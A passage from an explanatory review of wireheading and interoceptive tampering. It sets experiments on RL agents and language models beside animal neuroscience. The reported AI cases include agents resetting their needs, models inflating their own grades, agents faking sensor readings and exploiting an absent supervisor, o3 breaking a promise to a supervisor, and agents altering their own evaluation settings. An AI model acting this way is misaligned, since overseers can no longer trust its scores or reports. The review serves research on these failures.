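At 1/20, all 10 runs counted as farming under the rule that Metoyer had fixed in advance, and 9 of 10 did under a later rule that put successful agents in a separate category. No agent with these needs farmed when normalisation was off. In KeyCorridor, agents repeatedly picked up the key early in training, but all 80 runs without a reset eventually solved the task, and almost all had dropped the habit by then.

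Farming did not increase need reward either. The grasp need grows back between pick-ups, and that growth counts as negative reward, so a cycle that returns the need to its starting level gains nothing. The farmers also neglected their other needs. At a growth rate of 1/20, their open need stayed at its maximum and their explore need stayed close to it, and they lost between 1.27 and 1.54 of need reward per episode.

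Metoyer first tried to explain farming as a response to incentives, using a formula that combined the growth rate, the discount factor and the weight given to the needs. According to the formula, lowering the discount factor to 0.95 should have led to farming in at most 2 of 10 runs, but agents farmed in 7, the same number as before. Another possible explanation was that agents took up farming before they discovered the goal. Starting them in the goal's room early in training should then have reduced farming, but 10 of 20 still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without this head start.

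When Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed bonus for every pick-up and similar event, all 20 agents farmed even without normalisation. They picked up objects about 297 times per episode and received a reward of around 77, roughly a hundred times the cap on the needs. These agents were collecting a large reward that the designer had failed to limit, whereas the agents with needs kept farming even though it lost them reward.

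### Limits of the experiment and a follow-up

The study covers two small tasks and a single algorithm with nearly fixed settings. One setting gives the agent a small bonus for keeping its policy random. Metoyer did not vary this bonus. The failed policies were close to fully random, so a smaller or larger bonus might change the result.

The reset was always available, and it carried no penalty except in the experiment that imposed one. An agent choosing actions at random finds it within about seven steps. A physical robot is unlikely to find the exact command that overwrites its gauge so quickly by chance, so the failure rate in this experiment is a poor guide to how often such a robot would tamper.

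Metoyer fixed the predictions before each main round of training but recorded the times privately, so readers cannot verify the dates. The results did not support nine of the 23 hypotheses, and some of these failed predictions changed the paper's claims. For example, Metoyer had expected farming to spread to KeyCorridor and agents with a reset to learn the task and then lose it. The checks on the real layouts came after all the experiments had finished. The original software also missed some pick-ups and door changes, including any on the last step of an episode.

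In a second study, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) fixed the problems with dating and event detection by publishing the plan online before running the experiment and using a corrected detector. This time a search algorithm chose the reward. It adjusted the weight, relief and growth of four needs (seeing new views, picking things up, dropping them, and operating doors or boxes) and kept the combination that best helped PPO learn DoorKey and one other task. The agents could not reset their needs during the search.

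Agents trained on this reward solved DoorKey in all 20 runs without a reset, but in only 4 with one. The reset cut their average success over training from 83% to 14%, below the 29% that agents reached in separate runs with the task reward alone. By the end, agents with the reset pressed it on 7.9% of steps, about half the random rate, and collected almost all of the reward available from their needs.

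In the reward that the search selected, only the need for new views grows back. A single press of the reset therefore removes the other three needs for the rest of the episode, so the agent earns nothing more for picking up the key or opening the door. The search did not screen out this weakness because no agent could exploit it during the search. Metoyer recommends that designers include foreseeable exploits, such as a reset, in the environments they use to select a reward.

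## Language models and other agents that influence their own scores

Metoyer's agents could reset their needs, but most other agents that can influence their own scores have no needs. A language model that grades its own answers, for example, has no battery to charge or motor to cool. Experiments on such agents are therefore relevant to interoceptive tampering only by analogy.

The reward channel has the same layout in these agents as in an agent that monitors its own battery. The reward is computed from a reading of a true quantity, and the agent can influence the reading. When a language model grades its own summary, the summary's quality corresponds to the battery's charge and the grade to the gauge's output, so an inflated grade is a falsified reading.

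The cap on total reward does not apply to a language model that grades its own answers. Under a drive-reduction reward, an agent gains from a false reading only once, but the model can gain from an inflated grade on every answer, much as a false reading avoids a level penalty at every step. Inflating grades also doesn't lead to physical failure, since the model can do it indefinitely without running out of charge.

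### When controlling the reading always pays

Africa and Ting's *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gives a formal condition under which wireheading beats doing the task. The agent's reward, between 0 and 1, depends only on what it observes. Task-focused actions can change an observation only by changing the world, while a wireheading action changes the observation directly. The proof makes three assumptions:

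- The wireheading action gives an expected reward of 1 in every state.
- No task-focused action gives an expected reward above some limit r, which is less than 1.
- The wireheading action is always available.

An agent that wireheads at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² and so on, which adds up to 1 / (1 − γ). No policy can earn more. An agent that begins with a task-focused action earns at most r on that step and at most γ / (1 − γ) afterwards. The difference between the two totals is at least

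1 / (1 − γ) − r − γ / (1 − γ) = 1 − r

With r = 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.9, wireheading is worth 10, and one step of honest work followed by the best possible future is worth at most 9.8. The gap of 0.2 is the same for every discount factor, so changing the agent's patience doesn't help. Ring and Orseau's reward seeker also chooses to wirehead when it is certain that the delusion box exists and honest behaviour earns less than the maximum.

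The battery robot meets these assumptions only in part. Under a drive-reduction reward, the first assumption fails because falsifying the gauge a second time brings no further reward. Under a level penalty, a falsified gauge gives the best possible reward at every step, but so does a full battery. The second assumption therefore fails at the set-point, where the robot gains nothing by tampering. The argument applies only while the robot is short of charge.

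### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested their prediction on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. ROUGE, an automatic measure, scored the summaries by their overlap with a reference text. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes a model's outputs more likely when they earn more reward than usual.

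| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompt, so a difference between them comes from the reward, not from self-assessment.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, accuracy was about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and 0.55 when they did not. Linking grades to reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation, but the models greatly overrated their summaries even without that link. The honest condition did not penalise wrong grades, so training did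 not push the models to correct them.

Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from using ROUGE to measure quality. A good summary can get a low ROUGE score because its wording differs from the reference, so a model that grades it highly isn't necessarily wrong. The tasks with clear answers don't have this problem. Inflation on film reviews was about 0.20 in the selfgrade condition. In the honest condition, it was near zero or negative on both reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed reward of 1 is a stronger incentive when an honest attempt has a low expected reward.

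The selfgrade condition is a severe test because the answer has no effect on the reward, so the model never has to choose between earning reward by working and earning it by inflating its grade. The experiment shows that a standard algorithm quickly learns to inflate the grade, but the fall in accuracy is expected, since nothing rewards accuracy. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may pursue both sources of reward, though training may just have left intact a skill the model already had.

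They also warn that separating grades from reward may not be enough for a more capable model, which might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it. They could not test this with their two small models.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* covers a wider set of loopholes, using four training environments that each have a different weakness. Language models trained in them learned to overstate the correctness of their answers and to manipulate an exposed score field. In some cases the models' ordinary performance stayed the same or improved as the exploit became more common, so a designer who watched only task performance would have missed it. The exploits also passed from a capable model to others trained on its outputs, and several were harder to remove when learned through reinforcement learning than when copied from another model.

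### Agents that can change what they see

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted a set of small grid worlds so that language models could play them as text. Each world has an observed reward and a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted. In the world closest to sensor falsification, the agent should water tomato plants, but it can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered.

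Four models played this game without any training on it. The figures are averages over 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

Three of the four models received much more reward than their watering justified. This is consistent with their having used the bucket, but it does not show that they were seeking reward. The prompts described the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, but did not mention tomatoes, goals or how the game awarded points, so a model could have walked to the bucket out of confusion.

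In another of the games, a high score was misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on a test of whether an agent avoids interfering with its own off-switch, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked into the tile and, after the shutdown, concluded that it had picked the object up.

#### What training added

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the worlds. They left out the tomato game, so their training results concern loopholes in the task, not tampering with observations. Training produced a gap between observed reward and hidden score. Before training, the models scored near the bottom and had no comparable gap.

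In the boat race, an agent earns reward by crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designer wants it to complete laps. The trained models stepped back and forth over a single arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, their observed reward settled at about 22 and their hidden score near zero, compared with about 50 for an agent that completes laps.

Çağatan and Zhao explain this as a failure of exploration, in which a model finds the loop at once and never tries a full lap. Their figures suggest that the incentive to try one was also weak. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without training, received an observed reward of only 24. The loop and the lap give almost the same reward, much like the battery robot's four ways of reducing its drive, so a model that had found one would gain little from finding the other.

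In a second world, a short route crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The designer wants the agent to avoid the tile every time. Here, crossing the tile when the supervisor is absent does earn more of the reward that training optimises. A 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, in a run that stopped before training finished.

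Several remedies made no difference:

- Judging each step separately, instead of whole episodes, left the results unchanged.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit.
- Extending the model's record of its own moves from 2 steps to 10 did not help it notice that it was repeating itself.
- A small bonus for random behaviour had no effect on the exploits, and a bonus ten times larger made the models' output incoherent.

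The last result is relevant to Metoyer's near-random agents, which also trained with a small bonus for randomness. But those agents barely settled on any strategy, whereas Çağatan and Zhao's models settled on one too early.

#### Dirt under the rug

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small cleaning task built around an unreliable sensor. Four of the grid's 25 squares are dirty and one holds a bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin, one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug. The sensor counts every square that does not look dirty, and its highest possible reading is 24.

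The rug affects this sensor much as the charged cell affects the battery robot's gauge. The sensor works, but the agent has changed what it measures. The reward is also similar in form to drive reduction, because the agent is rewarded at each step for the change in the reading and so can earn only a limited amount per episode.

Covering dirt raises the reading as much as picking it up, but covering is quicker because an agent carrying dirt has to visit the bin before it can pick up more. After 500 episodes of training, the agent finished with a reading of 23 and had delivered no dirt. Here too, a cap on the reward did not keep the agent doing its task.

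Osei then trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for covering dirt or still holding some at the end. Half of each training batch came from recorded demonstrations of honest cleaning. This agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four units, with the same final reading of 23. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations and the agent's performance fell back towards that of the first agent, so the penalty was not enough without them.

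Osei also proves that, in this grid, the gain in the sensor reading always equals the dirt delivered plus the number of penalised acts. However, the published figures partly conflict with the rest of the account. Osei lists one penalised act for the second agent, which covered nothing, so it must have been left holding a unit of dirt, but he writes that it abandoned none. The reported gains of the two agents are 2 and 3, yet both started from the same grid and finished at 23. The experiment also used only one fixed layout, so it is best read as a clear illustration of the problem.

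### Two earlier experiments

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir modified the game Snake, in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" that gave more reward than an ordinary seed but also made the snake grow faster, which made survival harder. They counted a choice as addictive if the agent took the drug for its immediate reward even though this left it worse off later.

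They derived a condition that would guarantee this behaviour. If the drug pays k times as much as a seed, k must satisfy

(k − 1) / γ > n² − L₀

where n is the width of the grid and L₀ the snake's starting length. On their 8 × 8 grid, with a starting length of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, k would have to exceed 55. They ran the experiment that was supposed to meet the condition with k = 6, which gives about 5.6 on the left and 60 on the right.

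Agents trained with the drug scored worse than agents trained without it. Those trained with it ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues acknowledge that these agents may have settled on a mediocre mixture of the two. The experiment shows that a tempting reward can hold back learning, but it is weak evidence of anything like addiction. The agents also never interfered with their reward channel, since the game awarded the extra points.

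The switchable television in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, which slowed agents rewarded for surprise, is more like the reset button. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the underlying problem to 1991 and describes several attempts to solve it.

One early proposal was to reward only prediction errors that shrink as the agent learns, since a random channel never becomes more predictable. Another was to have the agent focus on the parts of its view that its actions affect. That should make it ignore a television that flickers by itself, but it fails once the agent has the remote control, because its actions then change the picture. Rewarding rarely visited states worked reliably in small grid worlds, but many larger worlds have too many states to count. A self-regulating agent that can write to its own gauge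 is like the agent with the remote control, so a defence that assumes it cannot influence the signal will not help.

### Whether trained agents care about reward

Much of the theory of wireheading assumes an agent that tries to maximise reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training will not usually produce such an agent. The essay concerns policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, the algorithms used by Metoyer and by Africa and Ting.

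On this account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish and bins as it works, so the reward strengthens routines for recognising rubbish and picking it up. The reward doesn't create an interest in the button, because no routine concerned with the button was active. If the robot later understands what the button does, it may even have a reason not to press it, since doing so would reinforce button-pressing and erode its interest in rubbish.

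Turner also rejects the argument that agents will learn to wirehead because some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the most reward. The proofs require the agent to explore thoroughly, and an agent that never tries wireheading can't learn from the reward it would bring. Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead, but considers this irrelevant to the agents people train.

The argument gives little reassurance when an agent can easily discover tampering by accident. Metoyer's agents could hit the reset within a few random moves. Africa and Ting's models had to produce a grade with every answer, so the algorithm could reinforce a high grade even if the model had no concept of reward. Turner anticipates that an agent might press the button while exploring, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do. For the battery robot,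 that would mean letting it form charging habits before it could alter the gauge.

#### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Turner's essay leaves open what happens when training starts from a language model, which has already been trained on text about rewards and grading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies such models and defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

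A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions when the grader and developers prefer the same thing. To tell these models apart, Højmark and colleagues generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and the developers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same tasks. They measured reward-seeking by how much the copies' behaviour differed in line with the grader's described preferences.

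They applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it cannot finish its coding task without it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
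|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. It became honest only after seeing documents that described a grader who valued honesty, even though those documents also described developers who wanted the task finished at any cost.

The same trend appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew on average during training, while the relative influence of users, developers and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. Training that encourages cheating also increased the grader's influence. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to edit its own tests shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For another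 model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 points to 15.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, although a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in ways unrelated to their beliefs.

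#### How far the two accounts conflict

These results count against any general assumption that training leaves models indifferent to reward, but they do not settle Turner's narrower claim. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. In the promise test, breaking the promise both finishes the task and satisfies the grader. Another example fits Turner's definition better. When asked for an odd number, a late version of o3 answered 4 after reading a stray block of text that described a grader rewarding even numbers. But Højmark and colleagues selected that example to illustrate the behaviour, so it doesn't show how often the behaviour happens.

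The definition also covers a model that pleases its grader to protect some other goal. None of the tests let a model alter the reward itself, so a high score does not mean that a model would falsify a reading if it could.

Two other analyses argue that reward-seeking depends on the training. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that it becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied, because working out what earns reward helps with every task, while a habit such as putting rubbish in bins helps with only one. If that is right, a robot that learns to manage one battery is less likely to seek reward than a general-purpose agent with the same drive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that would do well in training, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise.

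### Agents in everyday use

Similar behaviour also occurs outside controlled experiments. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AI systems routinely hard-code answers to tests, train on test data and play down problems to score well. OpenAI reported that some of its agents altered their own evaluation settings in July 2026. These cases show that capable agents can access the systems that score them, but the agents were not regulating any internal need.

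An agent that a hobbyist released in 2026 comes closer. It gives Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, a simulated body with a form of interoception. The software derives signals from what the model writes, compares them with predicted values, and feeds the mismatch back to the model as it works. The developer warns that the system changes the agent's behaviour considerably, and that when the agent seems to have been stuck for a long time, it becomes much readier to resolve conflicts between its simulated "urges" and the constraints on it. The developer does not specify whether it usually resolves them in favour of the urges or the constraints.

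Unlike the battery robot, this agent earns no reward for bringing its signals back to normal, because they enter the model's context while it runs and do not train it. Its interoceptive channel is still unusually open to influence, because the signals come from the model's own text. A change in how the model writes could change the reading with no other change in its condition. The software also recalibrates the signals as it runs, so the range it treats as normal could drift towards whatever the agent has been doing. Neither effect has been measured. The developer released the system without evaluation tools and had not yet analysed several months of recorded runs, so the warning about urges and constraints rests on informal observation of a single system.

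## Animals and people whose needs are silenced or whose set-points move

Neuroscientists can now switch on and off the brain signals for some of the needs that animals must meet to survive. Their experiments resemble the battery robot more closely than any work on language models does, because they change the signal while the animal's real condition stays the same. In some experiments, the animal controls the switch, which shows whether it wants the change.

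### Why brain self-stimulation is a different case

The experiments that gave wireheading its name began with a rat in an open field. James Olds was sending quarter-second bursts of current into its brain when he noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last one, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). Olds and Milner (1954) published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. Rats kept pressing a lever that delivered only a short burst of current to a brain region called the septal area, at rates similar to those for natural rewards (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*). An early survey of 76 sites in rats' brains found 36 that the animals would stimulate repeatedly and 11 that they avoided. Bursten and Delgado (1958) extended the finding to monkeys in *Positive reinforcement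 induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey*.

The current rewards the rat directly, without giving it food or water and without having to make a hungry rat seem full. The battery robot would do much the same if it wrote a high reward into its own memory. The cap on reward from drive reduction therefore does not apply. A thirsty rat that silenced its thirst would gain little by silencing it again, but the next pulse of current can be as rewarding as the last.

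In practice, an electrode can blur this distinction. *The Forebrain Thirst Circuit Drives Drinking through Negative Reinforcement* (Leib, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2017) describes a classic puzzle about the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature. Applying electric current to its lateral part makes animals eat, yet they also work to receive that current, which is odd if hunger is unpleasant. An electrode excites many kinds of cell near its tip, so it may have produced hunger and reward together.

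### Silencing hunger and thirst

Optogenetics later let researchers control one kind of cell at a time. They give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, then switch them on or off with light from a fibre implanted in the brain. Allen, DeNardo and colleagues (2017), in *Thirst-associated preoptic neurons encode an aversive motivational drive*, used this method on mice. They targeted neurons in the median preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus, that become active after a mouse has gone 48 hours without water.

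Silencing these neurons made thirsty mice drink less, although they were as short of water as before. Activating the neurons with light made mice that had drunk their fill start drinking again, and they stopped when the light went off. Faster pulses of light made them drink more. In both tests the researchers in effect falsified the mice's internal signal of their need for water, and the mice acted on the false signal.

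#### Working to end a false thirst

Allen and colleagues then kept the neurons active with light and gave the mice a lever that turned the light off for 20 seconds with each press. The mice pressed throughout 30-minute sessions without any sign of having had enough, and they pressed more often when the stimulation was faster. Medical Xpress' *Research uncovers the neurons that drive thirst* (2017) reports Allen's conclusion that animals drink to "feel less bad", more to escape discomfort than to pursue pleasure.

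Leib and colleagues found the same response with three connected groups of thirst neurons. Mice pressed about 850 times to stop stimulation in the median preoptic nucleus, but only 169 and 134 times to stop it in two regions that send signals there.

A need signal can evidently be unpleasant enough to make an animal work to remove it, which is a possible motive for tampering. But the light gave the mice a thirst that did not come from a lack of water, so each press removed a false reading rather than creating one.

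#### Seeking a false fullness

*Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) describes something closer to tampering. AGRP neurons become active when a mouse is short of food. Mice avoided having these neurons activated and came to prefer flavours and places that the researchers had paired with silencing them. Silencing the neurons supplies no calories, so a fall in the hunger signal was enough to make a flavour or place attractive.

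D'Agostino, Lyons and colleagues (2016), in *Appetite controlled by a cholecystokinin nucleus of the solitary tract to hypothalamus*, studied a pathway that signals fullness and starts from brainstem neurons that respond to nutrients. They put mice in a box with two identical chambers, one of which triggered light that activated the pathway. Well-fed mice had no preference, but hungry mice, with no food in the box, preferred the chamber that triggered the light. In a T-shaped maze, hungry mice also came to prefer the arm that activated the pathway. The researchers suggest that the light relieved the unpleasantness of hunger by imitating the state after a meal.

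These animals do seek out a false reading of a need, but each group had only five or six mice, and the sessions lasted 10 to 20 minutes. The mice also never had to choose between eating and merely feeling fed, much like a robot that can falsify its battery gauge but has no charging dock. The experiment therefore cannot show whether they would have preferred the light to a meal.

In a longer experiment, D'Agostino and colleagues used a drug to activate the fullness neurons in mice twice a day for four days. The mice ate less and lost weight. After the treatment ended, they temporarily ate more than usual and returned to their original weight within about 48 hours. The artificial signal had hidden their energy shortfall without correcting it, as the battery robot's false reading hides its low charge until the reading lapses.

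#### A different account of hunger

*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* challenges the idea that hunger works mainly by being unpleasant. AGRP neurons quickly become less active when a mouse detects food, so their firing at that moment cannot fully explain why it keeps eating. The researchers activated the neurons before a meal and stopped when the food arrived. The mice came to prefer the flavours and foods that followed this treatment, and a single trial could make them overeat that food later.

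On this account, a hunger signal makes food more attractive for some time after the signal stops. An animal that silenced its AGRP neurons just before a meal might therefore still want to eat, whereas the battery robot has no reason to charge once its gauge reads full. The two accounts may be compatible, since the food in these trials arrived just as an unpleasant signal ended, and relief could have contributed to the preference.

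### Water without reward, and reward without food

Animals can also meet a need without being rewarded for it. Keramati and Gutkin describe a 1969 experiment in which McFarland trained thirsty animals to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working and a yellow one started. The yellow key delivered water to the mouth for one group and the same amount straight to the stomach through a tube for the other.

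The group that received water by mouth switched to the yellow key, pecked it more and more, then slowed down as their thirst faded. The other group never switched, although each peck would have relieved their thirst. In further tests, animals received part of their water by each route, and the total amount alone determined when they stopped.

McFarland's results suggest that the mouth provides the reward for drinking, while the water itself stops the drinking. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced both results with their model, which separates a drink's estimated effect from its actual effect. A simulated agent that received half of each drink directly into its stomach worked for water more slowly than one that received it all by mouth, but both took in the same total amount.

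Signals from the mouth also seem able to quiet thirst, at least for a while. According to *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms*, thirst neurons combine these signals with information about the blood, which would explain why drinking satisfies so quickly and why cooling the mouth eases thirst. Cooling the mouth adds no water to the body, so this relief is a mild form of artificial satiation. Allen and colleagues found that thirst neurons became less active within about a minute when mice drank freely, but stayed active when the mice licked an empty bottle, so the movements of drinking were not enough to quiet them.

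#### Saccharin and sham feeding

Saccharin produces the opposite of McFarland's result, because it tastes like food but provides no nourishment. Sham feeding takes this further by letting an animal eat real food, which drains out through an opening in its stomach or gullet before the gut can absorb it. These animals eat far more than in a normal meal, because tasting and swallowing keep rewarding them while the gut's usual signals of fullness are missing or much weaker.

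Sham feeding is therefore more like the dead dock, which keeps giving the robot credit, than the charged cell, which holds the gauge at full. An animal can keep eating if a substitute falsifies only the early estimate, but it would stop if the substitute also falsified the later measurement.

Food that skips the mouth may stop being rewarding, as water did in McFarland's experiment. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that animals do not find food rewarding when it goes directly into a vein or, in some cases, even into the stomach. But the gut does play some part in reward. D'Agostino and colleagues found that sugar or amino acids delivered to the stomach activated the fullness neurons, while plain water did not. Hungry mice later sought out activation of the pathway from those neurons.

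*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* draws an informal parallel with bulimia, an eating disorder in which some people vomit after eating. It suggests that they ease their hunger while absorbing few calories. The proposed mechanism is doubtful because the paper attributes this relief to the release of ghrelin, a hormone that Keramati and Gutkin describe as a hunger signal that stimulates eating. People with bulimia also have motives that a theory of hunger does not cover, so the disorder is weak evidence about artificial satiation.

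### When the body changes its own targets

#### Fever

A feverish person shivers and looks for blankets until their temperature reaches a higher level, which the body then defends. Physiologists usually describe this as a raised set-point. Yoshida and colleagues explain fever without a change in set-point. They propose that an infection pushes an immune variable off target and that the extra heat helps bring it back. The body tolerates a temporary temperature error because this reduces its total error later.

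On either account, fever widens the gap between the body's temperature and its set-point, unlike a tampering shift. If the body is at 37 °C and its set-point rises from 37 °C to 39 °C, the squared-gap drive for temperature goes from 0 to 4, and the person feels cold. The battery robot's shift closes its gap, which removes its drive.

#### Torpor

The direction of a change does not always show whether it is tampering. When food is scarce, mice can enter torpor, a state in which their body temperature and energy use fall for hours. Hrvatin and colleagues (2020), in *Neurons that regulate mouse torpor*, found neurons in the hypothalamus that were active as fasting mice entered this state. Activating these neurons produced a torpor-like state in mice with plenty of food, and silencing them disrupted torpor in fasting mice.

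In *A discrete neuronal circuit induces a hibernation-like state in rodents*, Takahashi and colleagues (2020) also cooled mice by activating neurons in the hypothalamus. The mice still produced more heat when their surroundings became colder, but they regulated their temperature around a lower target. The treatment had a similar effect on rats, which do not normally enter torpor.

These results show that activating a small set of cells can shift an animal's set-point while regulation continues around the new value. The battery robot also keeps regulating after it lowers its target to 0.4, but its shift only hides a shortage, whereas torpor saves a starving mouse energy it needs. The same shift doesn't serve that purpose in a well-fed mouse, so an observer would have to know about the food supply to judge whether it was appropriate.

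In both studies, the researchers controlled the neurons and did not test whether a mouse would activate them to escape an unpleasant state. Torpor is therefore good evidence that set-points can move, but not that animals move them for relief.

#### Targets that no part of the brain stores

Some biological set-points may not exist as separate targets. Keramati and Gutkin discuss the settling-point theory, in which a stable body weight, for example, is the level at which opposing influences balance. They reply that such a system can have the same mathematical description as one with a set-point. The difference still matters for tampering, because the battery robot can change one stored number, while an animal whose weight settles in this way would have to change the influences, such as its appetite or the food around it.

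### Drug dependence as a moved set-point

Addictive drugs provide the best-known case in which an animal's own actions may move its set-point. In *Transition from Moderate to Excessive Drug Intake* (1998), Ahmed and Koob let rats give themselves cocaine for one hour or six hours a day. Intake stayed fairly stable in the one-hour group but rose in the six-hour group. Ahmed and Koob proposed that long access had raised the rats' hedonic set-point, so they needed more of the drug's effect to be satisfied.

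*Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati et al., 2017) expressed a similar idea in terms of drive reduction. Cocaine brings an internal variable closer to its target, but heavy use gradually moves the target further away, so a dose that was once enough leaves a deficit.

The battery robot lowers its target to escape a deficit, whereas the drug user's target moves away from the user's current state, which creates a deficit. This shift is a side effect of taking the drug and does not directly benefit the animal, but it can still sustain drug-taking. If the brain does not register the moving target as a loss, each new deficit gives the next dose something to relieve. Similarly, the robot whose set-point moves are exempt keeps earning reward by following its target back and forth.

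#### Rival accounts

Tolerance can develop without any change of set-point. In the alcohol experiment that Keramati and Gutkin modelled, animals that had learned to raise their body temperature in response to a cue became warmer than normal when the cue came without an injection. The learned response weakened after four days of cues without injections. A missing dose can therefore push the body away from an unchanged set-point, because the body has prepared for the dose.

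Incentive theories of addiction hold that people increasingly want drugs and are drawn to the cues associated with them, even if the drug brings no more pleasure and the person is not in withdrawal. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* describes an experiment by Morrison and Berridge that shows how quickly wanting can change. Animals that had disliked very salty water pursued it as soon as they were short of salt for the first time. Keramati and Gutkin object that one version of incentive theory cannot explain why animals warm themselves before an alcohol injection, because their temperature is still normal when the cue appears.

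A third explanation is habit, which does not require a set-point to move. After many repetitions, a situation may trigger drug-taking automatically, whether or not the person expects relief or pleasure.

The amount an animal consumes may not distinguish these accounts. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, a fixed bonus for an especially tasty food has the same effect on behaviour as a raised set-point. They used the bonus to simulate overeating. The simulated agent's internal state returned to the set-point when only normal food was available, but settled above it when the food was tastier and equally nutritious. A drug that supplied a direct bonus could therefore produce the same pattern of intake as one that moved a set-point.

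Allen suggests that the unpleasant drive behind thirst may have a counterpart in addiction. Such a counterpart would fit the set-point account, but it would also fit any other account in which users take a drug to escape discomfort. The thirst experiments did not involve drugs of abuse, so they cannot show which of these accounts is correct.

### Changes that animals seek out

The evidence about motives comes only from experiments in which the animal controls the change.

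| Change | Closest route | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing thirst neurons in thirsty mice | Sensor falsification | The experimenter |
| Activating a fullness pathway in hungry mice | Sensor falsification | The mouse, by choosing where to go |
| Pausing artificial thirst | None, because it removes a false signal | The mouse, by pressing a lever |
| Drinking saccharin | Artificial satiation | The animal, by drinking |
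| Activating torpor neurons | Set-point shift | The experimenter |
| Taking cocaine for six hours a day | Possible set-point shift | The rat controls the dose, but not the shift |

The animals in the table that seek out false relief use something people have supplied, such as a sweetener or a chamber wired to a laser. They do not need to understand how it works. Once the means are within reach, an animal can find false relief by trial and error, as when a hungry mouse wanders into the right chamber and notices that it feels better there.

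None of these experiments shows an animal moving a set-point because the move brings relief. Showing that would require giving a cold mouse control over the neurons that lower its target temperature and checking whether it activated them to stop feeling cold. The researchers would also have to rule out that activating the neurons was rewarding for some other reason.

### What limits tampering in animals

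#### The body checks again later

A false signal of food usually has only a brief effect. *Neural Circuitry for Stress Information of Environmental and Internal Odor Worlds* describes how AGRP neurons quieten briefly when an animal smells food, but stay quiet for long only when it has eaten enough. Thirst neurons also respond to how much water a mouse drinks. When Allen and colleagues made mice press a lever six times for each drink, the neurons' activity fell more slowly than when one press was enough. The activity did not fall when pressing brought no water.

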